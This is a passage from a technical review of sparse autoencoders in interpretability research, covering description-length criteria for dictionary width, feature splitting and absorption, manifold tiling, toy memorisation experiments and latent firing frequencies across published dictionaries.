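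These thresholds depend on how precisely the sender has to transmit each direction. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that this precision affects the balance between the two parts of the code. It also describes an alternative, the prequential code, which never sends the model's parameters. The sender and receiver both train the same model on the data sent so far and use it to encode the next piece. The model has not yet trained on a piece when it is encoded, so a stored example saves bits only if it occurs again.

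Testing on held-out data works for a similar reason, so the MNIST result does not depend on counting the dictionary's bits in the description length. All the SAEs in that comparison had to reach an error of 0.0150 on images they had not trained on, so storing the training images was not enough. Counting the dictionary would strengthen the result. At 5 bits per pixel, one MNIST latent takes 3,920 bits, so a dictionary of 10,000 latents would add about 650 bits per training image. The shortest description would then probably come from a narrower SAE.

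However, a held-out test cannot rule out the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues describe. Counting the bits needed to name the active latents helps here, because each name takes log₂ D bits, and that number keeps growing as the latents fill the space. A criterion for choosing the width therefore needs to include the bits for the names, and also either include the bits for the dictionary or measure the error on new data.

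### When a combination should have its own latent

Compression alone does not make a description readable. A powerful nonlinear network might encode activations in fewer bits than an SAE, but the meaning of each number in its code could depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require "independent additivity", which means that the explanation of several active latents together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations. For example, someone who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" separately also understands "big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, a researcher might have to study how latents interact, and 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs.

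An SAE's decoder meets the requirement of independent additivity because it only adds directions together. A dictionary with one latent per example also meets it, since only one latent is active at a time, so the requirement does not prevent memorising. It does determine how to count bits. If a person reads each latent separately, the code should describe each one separately too, so the description length is a sum of entropies, one per latent.

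Counting bits in this way sometimes discourages latents for combinations. Suppose properties A and B are each either present or absent, and each occurs on 10% of inputs. The SAE can use one latent for each property, with both active when the properties occur together. Or it can use three latents that are never active together, for "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". Both options give the same reconstruction.

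| Inputs with both properties | L0 with two latents | L0 with three latents | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The third latent lowers L0 in both rows, so an SAE trained only for accurate reconstruction and low L0 would always add it. Minimising description length would leave it out when the overlap is 1%, the rate expected if the properties were independent. Knowing that A is present then gives no information about B, so the extra latent only makes the description longer. When the overlap is 8%, most inputs with A also have B. Describing A and B separately uses bits to repeat that fact, and the combined latent avoids this repetition. For properties this common, the third latent starts to shorten the description when they occur together on about 2.5% of inputs.

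These figures again leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At an overlap of 8%, the third latent saves 0.253 bits per input, so it would take about 21,000 inputs to offset the 5,376 bits for a GPT-2 direction. According to the blog version, a latent for a combination is harder to justify in an SAE of fixed width, because it takes the place of one that could represent something new. The choice is then between a shorter description and a more accurate one.

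The two-property example offers little assurance against memorising whole inputs. Combining a pair of latents removes one latent from the description, but using a single latent for a complete GPT-2 activation removes 64. The particular set of 65 latents active on a token may occur only once in 300 million tokens, but its expected frequency would be far lower if the latents were independent. By the same calculation that rejected "A and B" at an overlap of 1%, this combination is worth its own latent unless the description length also includes the bits needed to store it.

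Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a property that always comes with another, as being a bird comes with being an animal. An ordinary SAE can have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. In a hierarchy, the sender instead reports whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. They show that this hierarchy, which keeps a general animal latent, always takes fewer bits.

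However, the saving is small when the properties are rare. If 10% of inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds, the two separate latents take 0.573 bits per input and the hierarchy takes 0.569, a saving of less than 1%. The hierarchy also raises L0 from 0.10 to 0.15, because two latents are active on every bird. Training for low L0 would therefore favour the separate latents.

The general animal latent has even this small advantage only under the hierarchical code. Without that code, an SAE with one latent for all animals and another for birds has to describe the two separately, which takes 0.755 bits. The description is then shorter if the animal latent doesn't fire on birds. So for an ordinary SAE, choosing the shortest description can favour narrower latents over general ones. To use the hierarchical code, the encoder and decoder would need the hierarchy built in.

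### Using description length to choose a width

The method requires training many SAEs with different widths and values of L0 until several reach the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues list the computation this search requires as a limitation. The search is manageable for GPT-2 Small, where Bloom trained an SAE with 25,000 latents in about three hours. An earlier one with 50,000 latents took about 20 hours and cost around $10. Searching over dozens of SAEs would be far more expensive for a dictionary of 16 million latents on a much larger model. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss, so that a single SAE could learn a short description directly.

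The digit experiment gives some reason to expect that a best width exists, since the description length first fell and then rose as width increased. The paper also cites earlier synthetic experiments in which the entropy dipped at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features. On MNIST, the description length and the number of dead latents began to rise at about the same width, although the paper did not test this link systematically. If it held more widely, counting dead latents would be a much easier way to detect an excessive width.

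The best width also depends on how much error the researcher accepts, so a given model may have no single best width. According to the blog version, the method might still select a memorising solution for some datasets and error tolerances. One reader asked whether one SAE could be better when few bits are available and another when many are. The person who replied expected this to happen when all latents use the same precision, but had not tested it.

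In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance by testing how much error DINOv3, a vision model, could have in its activations while still performing its tasks well. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely. Classifying images and outlining objects remained almost as accurate when only 80% of the variance survived, while estimating depth needed about 90%. Unlike the description length in the digit experiment, theirs also includes the bits for the error left after reconstruction and, for each token, a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. With these additions, a dictionary of stored examples would no longer have a short description length.

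Fel and colleagues used description length to compare SAEs with dictionaries made of blocks, where each block is a small group of directions that the code switches on or off together. Reconstruction kept improving with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so it could not be used to choose the best design. Description length was shortest for blocks of two to four directions at every width they tested. A block can represent a continuous property, such as the orientation of a curve, which an ordinary SAE divides among many latents. The comparison therefore used description length to choose the block size, but not the width.

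*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) used description length in the same limited way, on models that predict driving scenes. The experimenters chose 1,024 blocks of four directions to match an SAE with 4,096 latents, and chose 64 active blocks to balance reconstruction against sparsity. Description length determined only the number of directions per block. Four was best in all 216 comparisons with different assumptions, including some that did not count the bits needed to store the dictionary. This makes the choice of block size more convincing, but a choice of width may depend more on the assumptions. For a dictionary with one latent per GPT-2 training token, counting the storage bits raises the total from 35 bits to 5,411.

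No published study appears to have chosen the width of a language model SAE by counting bits. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) comes closest, as it also treats an SAE as a way to communicate activations. But it assumes that the sender and receiver already share the SAE, and it measures message length by L0 alone. This measure places no limit on width because it leaves out both the bits needed to describe the dictionary and the extra bits needed to identify each active feature in a wider one.

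Their theory raises a wider doubt about using compression to find interpretable latents. It uses an idealised model in which each activation is a sum of perpendicular concept directions. If the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE with only one concept per latent needs more active latents to reconstruct equally well. The difference can be larger when concepts occur together more often. Similarly, in the example with A and B, a latent for the combination gives a shorter description when the overlap is 8%. The shortest description may therefore contain latents that a researcher would rather split into separate concepts.

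Mencattini and colleagues then used their theory to test existing measures of interpretability on SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma. A valid measure should show that making latents less mixed worsens reconstruction or L0. None of the widely used measures clearly passed. Scores from language models that write and check explanations of latents did worse than much simpler measures. The lack of a clearly valid measure makes it harder to test description length on language models, because a study would need to judge reliably whether the SAE with the fewest bits was also the most interpretable.

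An alternative to comparing finished SAEs is to penalise each latent during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty equal to each latent's greatest strength on any example, summed over all latents. Unlike the L1 penalty, this one does not increase when more examples use a latent at the same strength, so it favours sharing latents across examples over giving each example its own. One latent active at strength 1 on a hundred examples adds 1 to the penalty, while a hundred latents each active at strength 1 on a single example add 100.

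In the earlier example with the points (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), adding a diagonal latent lowered the L1 penalty from 4 to 3.41. If the new penalty has the same weight as L1, the total is 6 with two latents and 6.83 with three, so adding the diagonal latent now raises the total. It would lower the total again if the training data contained three copies of (1,1), because the reduction in L1 grows with each copy while the new penalty for the latent stays the same.

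## How do latents become narrower as the dictionary widens?

There are many degrees of narrowness between a latent for dogs and a latent for one sentence about a dog. A wider dictionary can have latents for labradors, for dogs in news reports or for the word "dog" after a comma. Latents narrow in several ways, most of which produce latents that still fire on new data.

### Combining features that often occur together

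Suppose every input contains one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any input, with two active at a time. With nine latents, the SAE can give each pair, such as "blue square", its own latent, so only one is active at a time. If the features are perpendicular and equally strong, both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, but the wider one has a lower L1 penalty and L0, as in the three-point example.

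The nine latents will also activate on new data, because it will contain more blue squares, but the nine-latent dictionary still generalises less well than the six-latent one. If the training data contained no blue squares, the wider dictionary would have only eight pair latents. With the constant b at zero, their best reconstruction of a blue square would combine "blue circle", "blue triangle", "red square" and "green square", and would leave a third of the activation's squared length unexplained. The six-latent dictionary would reconstruct it exactly from "blue" and "square".

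Till's argument, which Dorrell builds on, concerns SAEs with too few latents to represent every feature and combination of features. For example, an SAE with three latents might be trained on data with two common features that often occur together and one rare feature. The SAE may use one latent for each common feature and the third for the pair, leaving out the rare feature.

Whether it does so depends on the frequencies and on the penalty's weight λ. If all features have strength 1 and the active latents reconstruct them exactly, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, each time the pair occurs. A latent for the rare feature lowers the loss by 1 − λ each time that feature occurs, because it removes a squared error of 1 but adds a penalty of λ. The pair gets the latent if it occurs at least 15 times as often as the rare feature when λ is 0.1, or at least 1.7 times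 as often when λ is 0.5.

A fourth latent could represent the rare feature if the two common features always occur in the same proportion. If one is sometimes twice as strong as the other, a single direction cannot match every mixture, and the SAE may use the extra latents to represent more proportions of the same pair.

Toy experiments soon produced combined latents, but it is hard to call them mistakes. The experimenters built a small network with four features in two sets of two, and every input contained one feature from each set. Most of the SAEs learned latents for pairs of features rather than single features. Readers objected that nothing in such data singles out the original features. If a colour never appears without a shape, the pairs describe the data at least as naturally as the single features do.

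Features that co-occur by chance do not always produce combined latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four features that occurred independently, one on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. The SAE recovered all four features. It had no spare latents and a weak sparsity penalty, so using a latent for a pair of features would have done little to reduce its loss.

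There is some evidence that latents in a real dictionary combine simpler components. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second, much smaller SAE was trained on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. Using about four of its 2,304 latents per direction, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for Einstein breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This suggests that many latents share components, but the experiment used only the latents' directions, so it does not show that those components are separate features in GPT-2. The Einstein latent will also fire on new texts, as a latent for a single word does.

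### Splitting a concept into subtypes

The best-known example of feature splitting involves base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in a narrow dictionary. A wider one had separate latents for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes text in ASCII, the basic English character set.

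The saving is the same as for coloured shapes, except that the general feature is present in every case. Once each subtype has its own latent, a general latent is redundant.

All three base64 latents will fire on new documents that contain base64, so this split does not move the dictionary towards memorising. It can also show a researcher that the activations distinguish encoded text from other encoded data. However, no single latent now detects base64 in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and notes that the lost general category may be the one that matters for the network's behaviour.

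Chanin and colleagues measured splitting on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. For each letter, they trained a classifier on only the best latent, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the words that start with the letter and wrongly flags few others. They counted a split if adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

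In one SAE, a second latent raised the score for the letter L by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. One of the two latents covered words starting with a capital L, and the other covered words starting with a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues consider such splits harmless, because both parts are easy to find and some researchers may prefer them separate. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

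But splitting latents can also lower an SAE's loss when there are no subtypes to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on points drawn from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, where the only real structure is which cloud a point belongs to. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two, for penalty weights up to about 7. The 1,000 latents divide up random variation within each cloud. They are not stored examples, because the comparison assumes unlimited data, and they would fire just as often on new points. A latent that fires on new data may therefore still represent nothing meaningful.

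A less reassuring split occurred in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The position of a name has only two possible values, but it was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with nothing recognisable in common, and the sets barely overlapped. The latents may have split by individual examples, or along a real distinction that people fail to notice. Testing them on new prompts would help to distinguish these explanations.

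A concept has to split many times before each of its latents represents a single example. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 covers 300,000 of Bloom's 300 million training tokens. After 18 rounds of splitting in two, each resulting latent would cover about one token, but this concept alone would take up roughly 262,000 latents, more than ten times as many as each of Bloom's dictionaries contained.

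### General latents with gaps

When a concept splits completely, its general latent disappears. In feature absorption, the general latent remains and its strongest examples look right, but it does not activate on cases that a more specific latent now activates on instead. This makes absorption harder to notice than a complete split.

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an SAE with about 16,000 latents. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property directly from the activation, to recognise each first letter. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", although the probe and Gemma both handled that word correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

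The "short" latent carried the information about the letter in place of the general latent. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far Gemma's score for the correct letter dropped relative to the average wrong letter. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed just the S component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

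They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple setting. Take a parent feature P and a child feature C, such as "starts with S" and "short", with perpendicular directions of length one. C occurs only when P does. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at strength 1 − δ, and the child's latent fires at strength 1 along the direction C + δP. The reconstruction is

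(1 − δ)P + (C + δP) = P + C

This is exact for every δ, but the strengths sum to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest when the parent's latent is fully off. If P occurs on 25% of inputs and C on 5%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof allows the child's direction to become longer than one, but the saving does not depend on this. If every direction must have length one, the strengths add up to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. A more serious limit, which Shi and colleagues point out, is that the proof only compares solutions of this one form, so it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

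Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on toy data that broke some of the proof's assumptions. When the parent feature varied in strength, its latent usually still fired weakly alongside the child's, at 0.22 instead of 1 in a typical case, because the child's latent alone could not match the varying strength. On inputs where the parent feature was weaker than usual, its latent did not fire. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, absorption was milder and the parent's latent fired at 0.67. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because the SAE limits how many latents can fire and turning off the parent's latent leaves room for another.

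For language models, Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate as the share of words the probe classifies correctly for which all the latents for that letter are silent and a single other latent carries the letter information. The rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when L0 was lower. Shi and colleagues report that mean rates reached about 0.35. They also report that in SAEBench, a public benchmark, absorption worsened as width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents for every type of SAE except Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several widths at once.

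The direction of these trends is more reliable than the rates. The measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the general latent still fires weakly. But it also depends on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of false positives. It covers only first letters, and only the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B, because later layers move the letter information to another token.

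Both latents in the "short" example should work on new text. The specific one fires when "short" appears again, and the general one fires on S-words that have no latent of their own. But the general latent no longer fires on some S-words, and there is no list of these exceptions. A researcher who used a latent like this to monitor for a property would miss the exceptions without knowing it.

A datapoint feature could absorb a general latent in the same way. If one latent stored a whole passage, including the S direction of a word in it, the general S latent could stop firing on that passage and still fire on new ones. It would become unnecessary only if more specific latents covered nearly all of its training cases.

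### Why nested latents are unstable

Dorrell derived a more general result without assuming a particular form of absorption. Under the L1 loss, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires only when another latent also fires. It therefore cannot contain both a latent for labradors and one that fires on all dogs.

If a dictionary has both a dog latent and a labrador latent, a small change lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction the same. The change reduces the dog latent's strength on every labrador by a small fraction of the labrador latent's strength, and tilts the labrador latent's direction slightly towards "dog" to compensate. This is always possible because the dog latent is active on every labrador. If the labrador latent sometimes fired while the dog latent was at zero, the same change would require a negative strength, which an SAE does not allow.

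Dorrell's condition makes this precise for any pair of latents, A and B. Consider only the inputs on which A is off, find B's greatest strength among them and divide it by B's average strength over all inputs. Call the result m. If neither latent is active on at least one input, the pair can be part of an optimum only if

1 − cos θ ≤ m

where θ is the angle between their directions. For A = "dog" and B = "labrador", the labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off, so m is zero. The condition then holds only if the two directions are identical.

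Splitting solves the problem by replacing the dog latent with latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds. If labradors occur on one input in 1,000 and always activate their latent by the same amount, m is 1,000 for the labrador latent when the poodle latent is off. The left side never exceeds 2, so the pair passes easily. Absorption also solves the problem, because the dog latent then fires only on dogs without a latent of their own. The labrador latent fires when the dog latent is off, so m is again 1,000. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

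A related condition shows that a general latent in a narrow dictionary may already blend the subtypes that a wider dictionary separates. If "labrador" has no latent of its own, the dog latent's direction in an optimal dictionary has to include some of the labrador direction. Shi and colleagues describe a similar effect called hedging, in which an SAE with fewer latents than features merges correlated features, and does so more strongly the narrower it is.

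Dorrell tested the condition on one of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small. None of the 77 million pairs formed from 8,800 latents broke it. The test can fail, since the same SAE has nested pairs on French text and on code, which differ from its training data. But the result is weak evidence about the narrowest latents, because the test included only latents that fired on more than 0.2% of tokens, and a latent for a word like "labrador" fires far less often. A single exception can also make a pair pass. If the labrador latent fires once on a mention of Labrador in Canada while the dog latent is off, the two are no longer strictly nested.

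Passing the condition does not make a dictionary optimal, and training may not find an optimum anyway. In the toy data where the child feature occurred alone 5% of the time, latents that match the true features would pass, yet the trained SAE still showed partial absorption. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a larger departure from theory in 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data with nested features. The theory of optimal solutions predicts that a parent and child will merge into one latent, but this happened in none of the SAEs, and none recovered all the true features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but few of their latents matched any true feature. Dorrell's result explains why training tends to remove nested latents, but it does not guarantee that a clean set of subtypes will replace them.

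### Dividing up a continuous property

Some properties have no natural subtypes. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent days and months as positions on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with latents for ever shorter arcs, as in the example with 4, 8 and 24 latents. This kind of narrowing is called tiling. Each latent still fires on any new point in its arc, so tiling becomes memorising only when there are about as many arcs as data points. The more immediate risk is that the SAE uses many latents to tile common continuous properties, leaving fewer for rarer features.

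In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath estimated how large this effect could be. A feature manifold is a set of activations, such as a circle, that represents the values of a continuous property. They assumed that each latent serves only one feature and that training divides the latents among features to minimise the total loss. If a feature is either present or absent, one latent removes the reconstruction error, so a second adds nothing. A wider dictionary therefore learns more of these features, starting with the most common.

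For a manifold, the loss may keep falling slowly with every additional latent. Michaud and colleagues took the loss on a feature with n latents to be proportional to n^(−β), and the frequency of the i-th most common feature to be proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

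With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found if it is common enough. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold with a very small β and all the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

It is uncertain which case applies to real SAEs. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points spread over the surfaces of spheres. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency falls with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They took this to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, which would be the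 harmful case. But in their formula the exponent is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and point towards the harmless case. They also estimated α at between 0.07 and 0.34 from how language models improve with size, but this relies on what they call a highly speculative link between that improvement and the frequency of features.

Michaud and colleagues' strongest evidence against serious harm comes from manifolds whose points vary in length as well as direction, as they would if a feature varied in strength. On these manifolds, extra latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. The flat boundary of a ReLU latent probably explains this. To reconstruct both weak and strong versions of the same value, a latent's strength must be proportional to the point's length, which requires a threshold of zero. With that threshold, the latent fires on half of all directions,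 so it cannot respond only to a short arc. A TopK SAE separates inputs by angle, so it may not have this protection. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which also use thresholds.

If latents in real dictionaries tile heavily, many of them should have nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues did not find many such latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, these neighbours were dead latents, so the pairs were not sharing a manifold. An SAE for an image network had more near-identical latents, though some may have been duplicates.

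Other evidence suggests that some tiling does happen. Shi and colleagues cite a study of Llama 3.1 8B in which five types of SAE kept benefiting from extra latents on known manifolds, well beyond the number of dimensions those manifolds occupy. SAEs that used only two latents per dimension would have stopped benefiting much sooner. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling seriously limits the features that real SAEs learn.

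### Whether the network makes the same distinctions

Narrow latents might describe the network accurately. A model that has to continue base64 text may well process digits and letters differently, and a model that has to spell needs to distinguish "L" from "l". Latents for combinations of features can also be accurate. Shi and colleagues note that networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves. If a network represents "blue square" as a unit, an SAE with separate latents for "blue" and "square" would match how people describe the data but not how the network represents it.

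The split alone doesn't show whether the network makes the distinction, because the training objective rewards splitting either way. The two clouds of random points are an example with no subtypes at all. Dorrell makes the same point about hierarchies. The base64 latent would split even if the network had a general base64 feature with narrower ones beneath it, so the split is not evidence against such a hierarchy.

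Interventions would be more informative. If the network uses the distinction between letters and digits in base64, changing one of the two latents should affect its predictions differently from changing the other. Shi and colleagues suggest such a test for the ten or more latents that share the position of a name in GPT-2 Small, but found no study showing that those latents have distinct roles.

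## How do the size and repetition of the training data decide between examples and general patterns?

Feature splitting alone would give single examples their own latents only in an enormous dictionary. An example can get its own latent in a much smaller dictionary if the training data contain many copies of it, or too few cases of a general pattern for the SAE to learn that pattern. The clearest experiments on both conditions used a network simpler than an SAE.

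### Polygons of examples and a pentagon of features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a small network to compress 10,000 features into two numbers and then recover them. This toy model of superposition compresses its input, whereas an SAE expands it. But both have limited capacity, and training uses that capacity for whatever lowers the loss most.

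Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability 99.9% and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so about ten features are active at a time. The experimenters scaled every input x to length one. The network computes

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has only two numbers. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′ on a fixed set of T inputs.

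When the number of training examples, T, is small, their hidden vectors h form a regular polygon with T corners, while the directions of the 10,000 features look disordered. The network has learned datapoint features, and two dimensions are enough for them because a straight line can separate any corner of a polygon from the others. When T is large, the examples no longer form a polygon. Five of the features form a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995.

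To follow the change from one solution to the other, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the hidden space each example has to itself:

‖h‖² / Σⱼ (ĥ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥ is h scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all training examples. The result is 1 if no other example has a component along h, and 1/T if all T examples have the same hidden vector. If the hidden vectors form a regular polygon, the result is 2/T, because the T examples share two dimensions equally. The same formula should give 2/5 for features arranged in a pentagon. The measured values were somewhat lower, because the neglected features still have small components that add up.

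Between the two solutions, neither examples nor features formed a clear pattern, and error on new inputs was highest. The average test error peaked at about 1.01, slightly worse than the error of exactly 1 that a network would get by always outputting zeros. As the amount of data increased, test error rose before it fell, which researchers call double descent. More passes through the data raised the peak, and a strong enough penalty on large weights removed it.

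The paper includes comments from two outside researchers who repeated the experiment. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages at different dataset sizes, with general features appearing at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made them less sparse, and still found double descent. The stages therefore seem to occur in a consistent order, although the exact dataset sizes are not reliable.

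One reader doubted that the first solution counts as memorising. If there are fewer examples than features, "T features, each present in one example" describes the data as well as "10,000 sparse features" and is shorter. Nothing in the training data shows which description is right. Two examples with ten active features each share a feature only about once in a hundred pairs, so even the correct features would have little to carry over between examples. The reply was that only the general solution predicts new inputs better than chance. This settles the question for this experiment, where the experimenters knew how they had made the data. For a language model, researchers can only find out whether latents are general by testing them on new text.

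Chris Olah, another of the paper's authors, used a version of the measure to look for stored examples in a network that classifies MNIST digits with 512 hidden units. For each training image, the measure finds the direction in which that image accounts for the largest share of all the images' squared activation. Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strangely drawn digits. An odd digit could score highly just for being odd, because the score is closely related to how improbable an image's activation is under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to all the images' activations. The high scores therefore don't establish that the network had memorised these digits, though Olah found that conclusion tempting.

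### Ten occurrences, or enough copies

Jermyn also found that the dataset size at which general features appear depends on how often each feature occurs. At every frequency tested, the network learned general features once the dataset was large enough for each feature to occur roughly 10 times. For features present in 0.1% of inputs, this means about 10,000 examples, which lies between the transitions at 5,000 and 20,000. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn also tested whether the weight penalty determines the transition by stopping the network from fitting more examples into its polygon, but changing the penalty did not move the transition.

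A dataset can also be large enough for a network to learn general features and still contain some examples many times. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network used one of its five directions for that example and learned only four general features. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and learned no general features.

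A rough calculation explains this. Learning a feature lowers the error each time the feature occurs. Storing an example lowers the error only on its copies, but on each copy it accounts for all the active features at once. If an example has K active features and appears R times, storing it is worth more than learning a general feature that occurs fewer than R × K times. In the toy data, where N features are equally common, this works out as R > T/N. Jermyn's results fitted

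R > 0.4 T/N

when T was large compared with N. At smaller values, the network needed more copies than the formula predicts, as with the example that appeared five times, for which the formula gives a threshold of 1.2. Both versions of the experiment had about ten active features per example, so they did not test how the threshold depends on K.

Repeating every example equally often doesn't change the best solution, whereas adding copies of one passage does. If every example appears ten times, R and T both grow tenfold, so the comparison between examples and features stays the same, as does the average loss. Additional passes only give training more time to reach the best solution. For a dataset without duplicates, Jermyn's formula favours storing examples only if there are fewer than about 2.5 examples per feature.

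### A theorem about networks that remove noise

In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result related to the toy experiments. Their theorem is about denoising autoencoders, which are trained to recover a clean example from a copy with random noise added. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a penalty on large weights.

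If the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and the data and penalty meet certain conditions, the loss has a local minimum at which the network stores every example. Each example has a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both a scaled copy of it, apart from a small correction that vanishes as the noise gets weaker. The remaining units have zero weights.

Noise favours storing examples for much the same reason that a sparsity penalty does in an SAE. A network that copied its input would let noise through in all d dimensions, giving an average error of dσ², where σ is the noise level. A network that stores examples projects the input onto one stored example, so noise gets through in only one direction and the error stays below σ² whatever the value of d.

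The theorem requires every pair of examples to have a negative inner product, which means they point in broadly opposite directions. This condition is strict, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 such vectors, which for GPT-2 Small would be 769 activations. The theorem also concerns only one of many local minima, so it does not show that training must end there. Zhang and colleagues report that similar behaviour occurs more widely. A network they trained on five photographs of faces stored the photographs in its weights, while a network trained on 10,000 photographs learned general facial patterns.

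An SAE differs in that its input has no added noise, its loss or activation rule limits how many latents are active, and it usually has far fewer latents than training examples. For networks with fewer units than examples, a second result describes a local minimum at which the units capture the main directions of variation within each cluster of data. A third result is closer to an SAE trained on web text. If some clusters consist only of copies of one example, there is a local minimum at which the network stores those examples and learns general patterns from the rest of the data. The theorem does not give the number of copies needed.

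The theory also predicts that a stored example strongly activates very few units. In the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, Zhang and colleagues used this pattern to detect 96% of memorised images with a false alarm rate of 1%. This test would be of little use inside an SAE, because training makes the SAE represent every input with a few latents.

### How often latents fire in real dictionaries

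The average number of times a latent fires during training is

tokens × L0 / width

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion GPT-4 tokens, so the average latent would fire 2,500 × L0 times, where L0 is the number of latents active per token. With an L0 of 32, that is 80,000 times.

Other SAEs vary widely in their number of latents and the amount of data used. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (2024) have between 16,400 and about a million latents. Outside language, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, collected 2.39 billion activations from one layer of the weather model GraphCast and trained an SAE with 4,096 latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change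 Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) used a much smaller dataset of video clips.

| Dictionary | Latents | Distinct tokens or activations | Per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan and Ouellette, weather | 4,096 | 2.39 billion | 583,000 |
| *Gemma Scope*, narrowest | 16,400 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 65,000 |
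| *Gemma Scope*, widest | 1 million | 16 billion | 16,000 |
| Bloom, GPT-2 Small | 25,000 | 300 million | 12,000 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion, if none repeated | 2,500 |
| V-JEPA video | 16,384 | 24.6 million | 1,500 |

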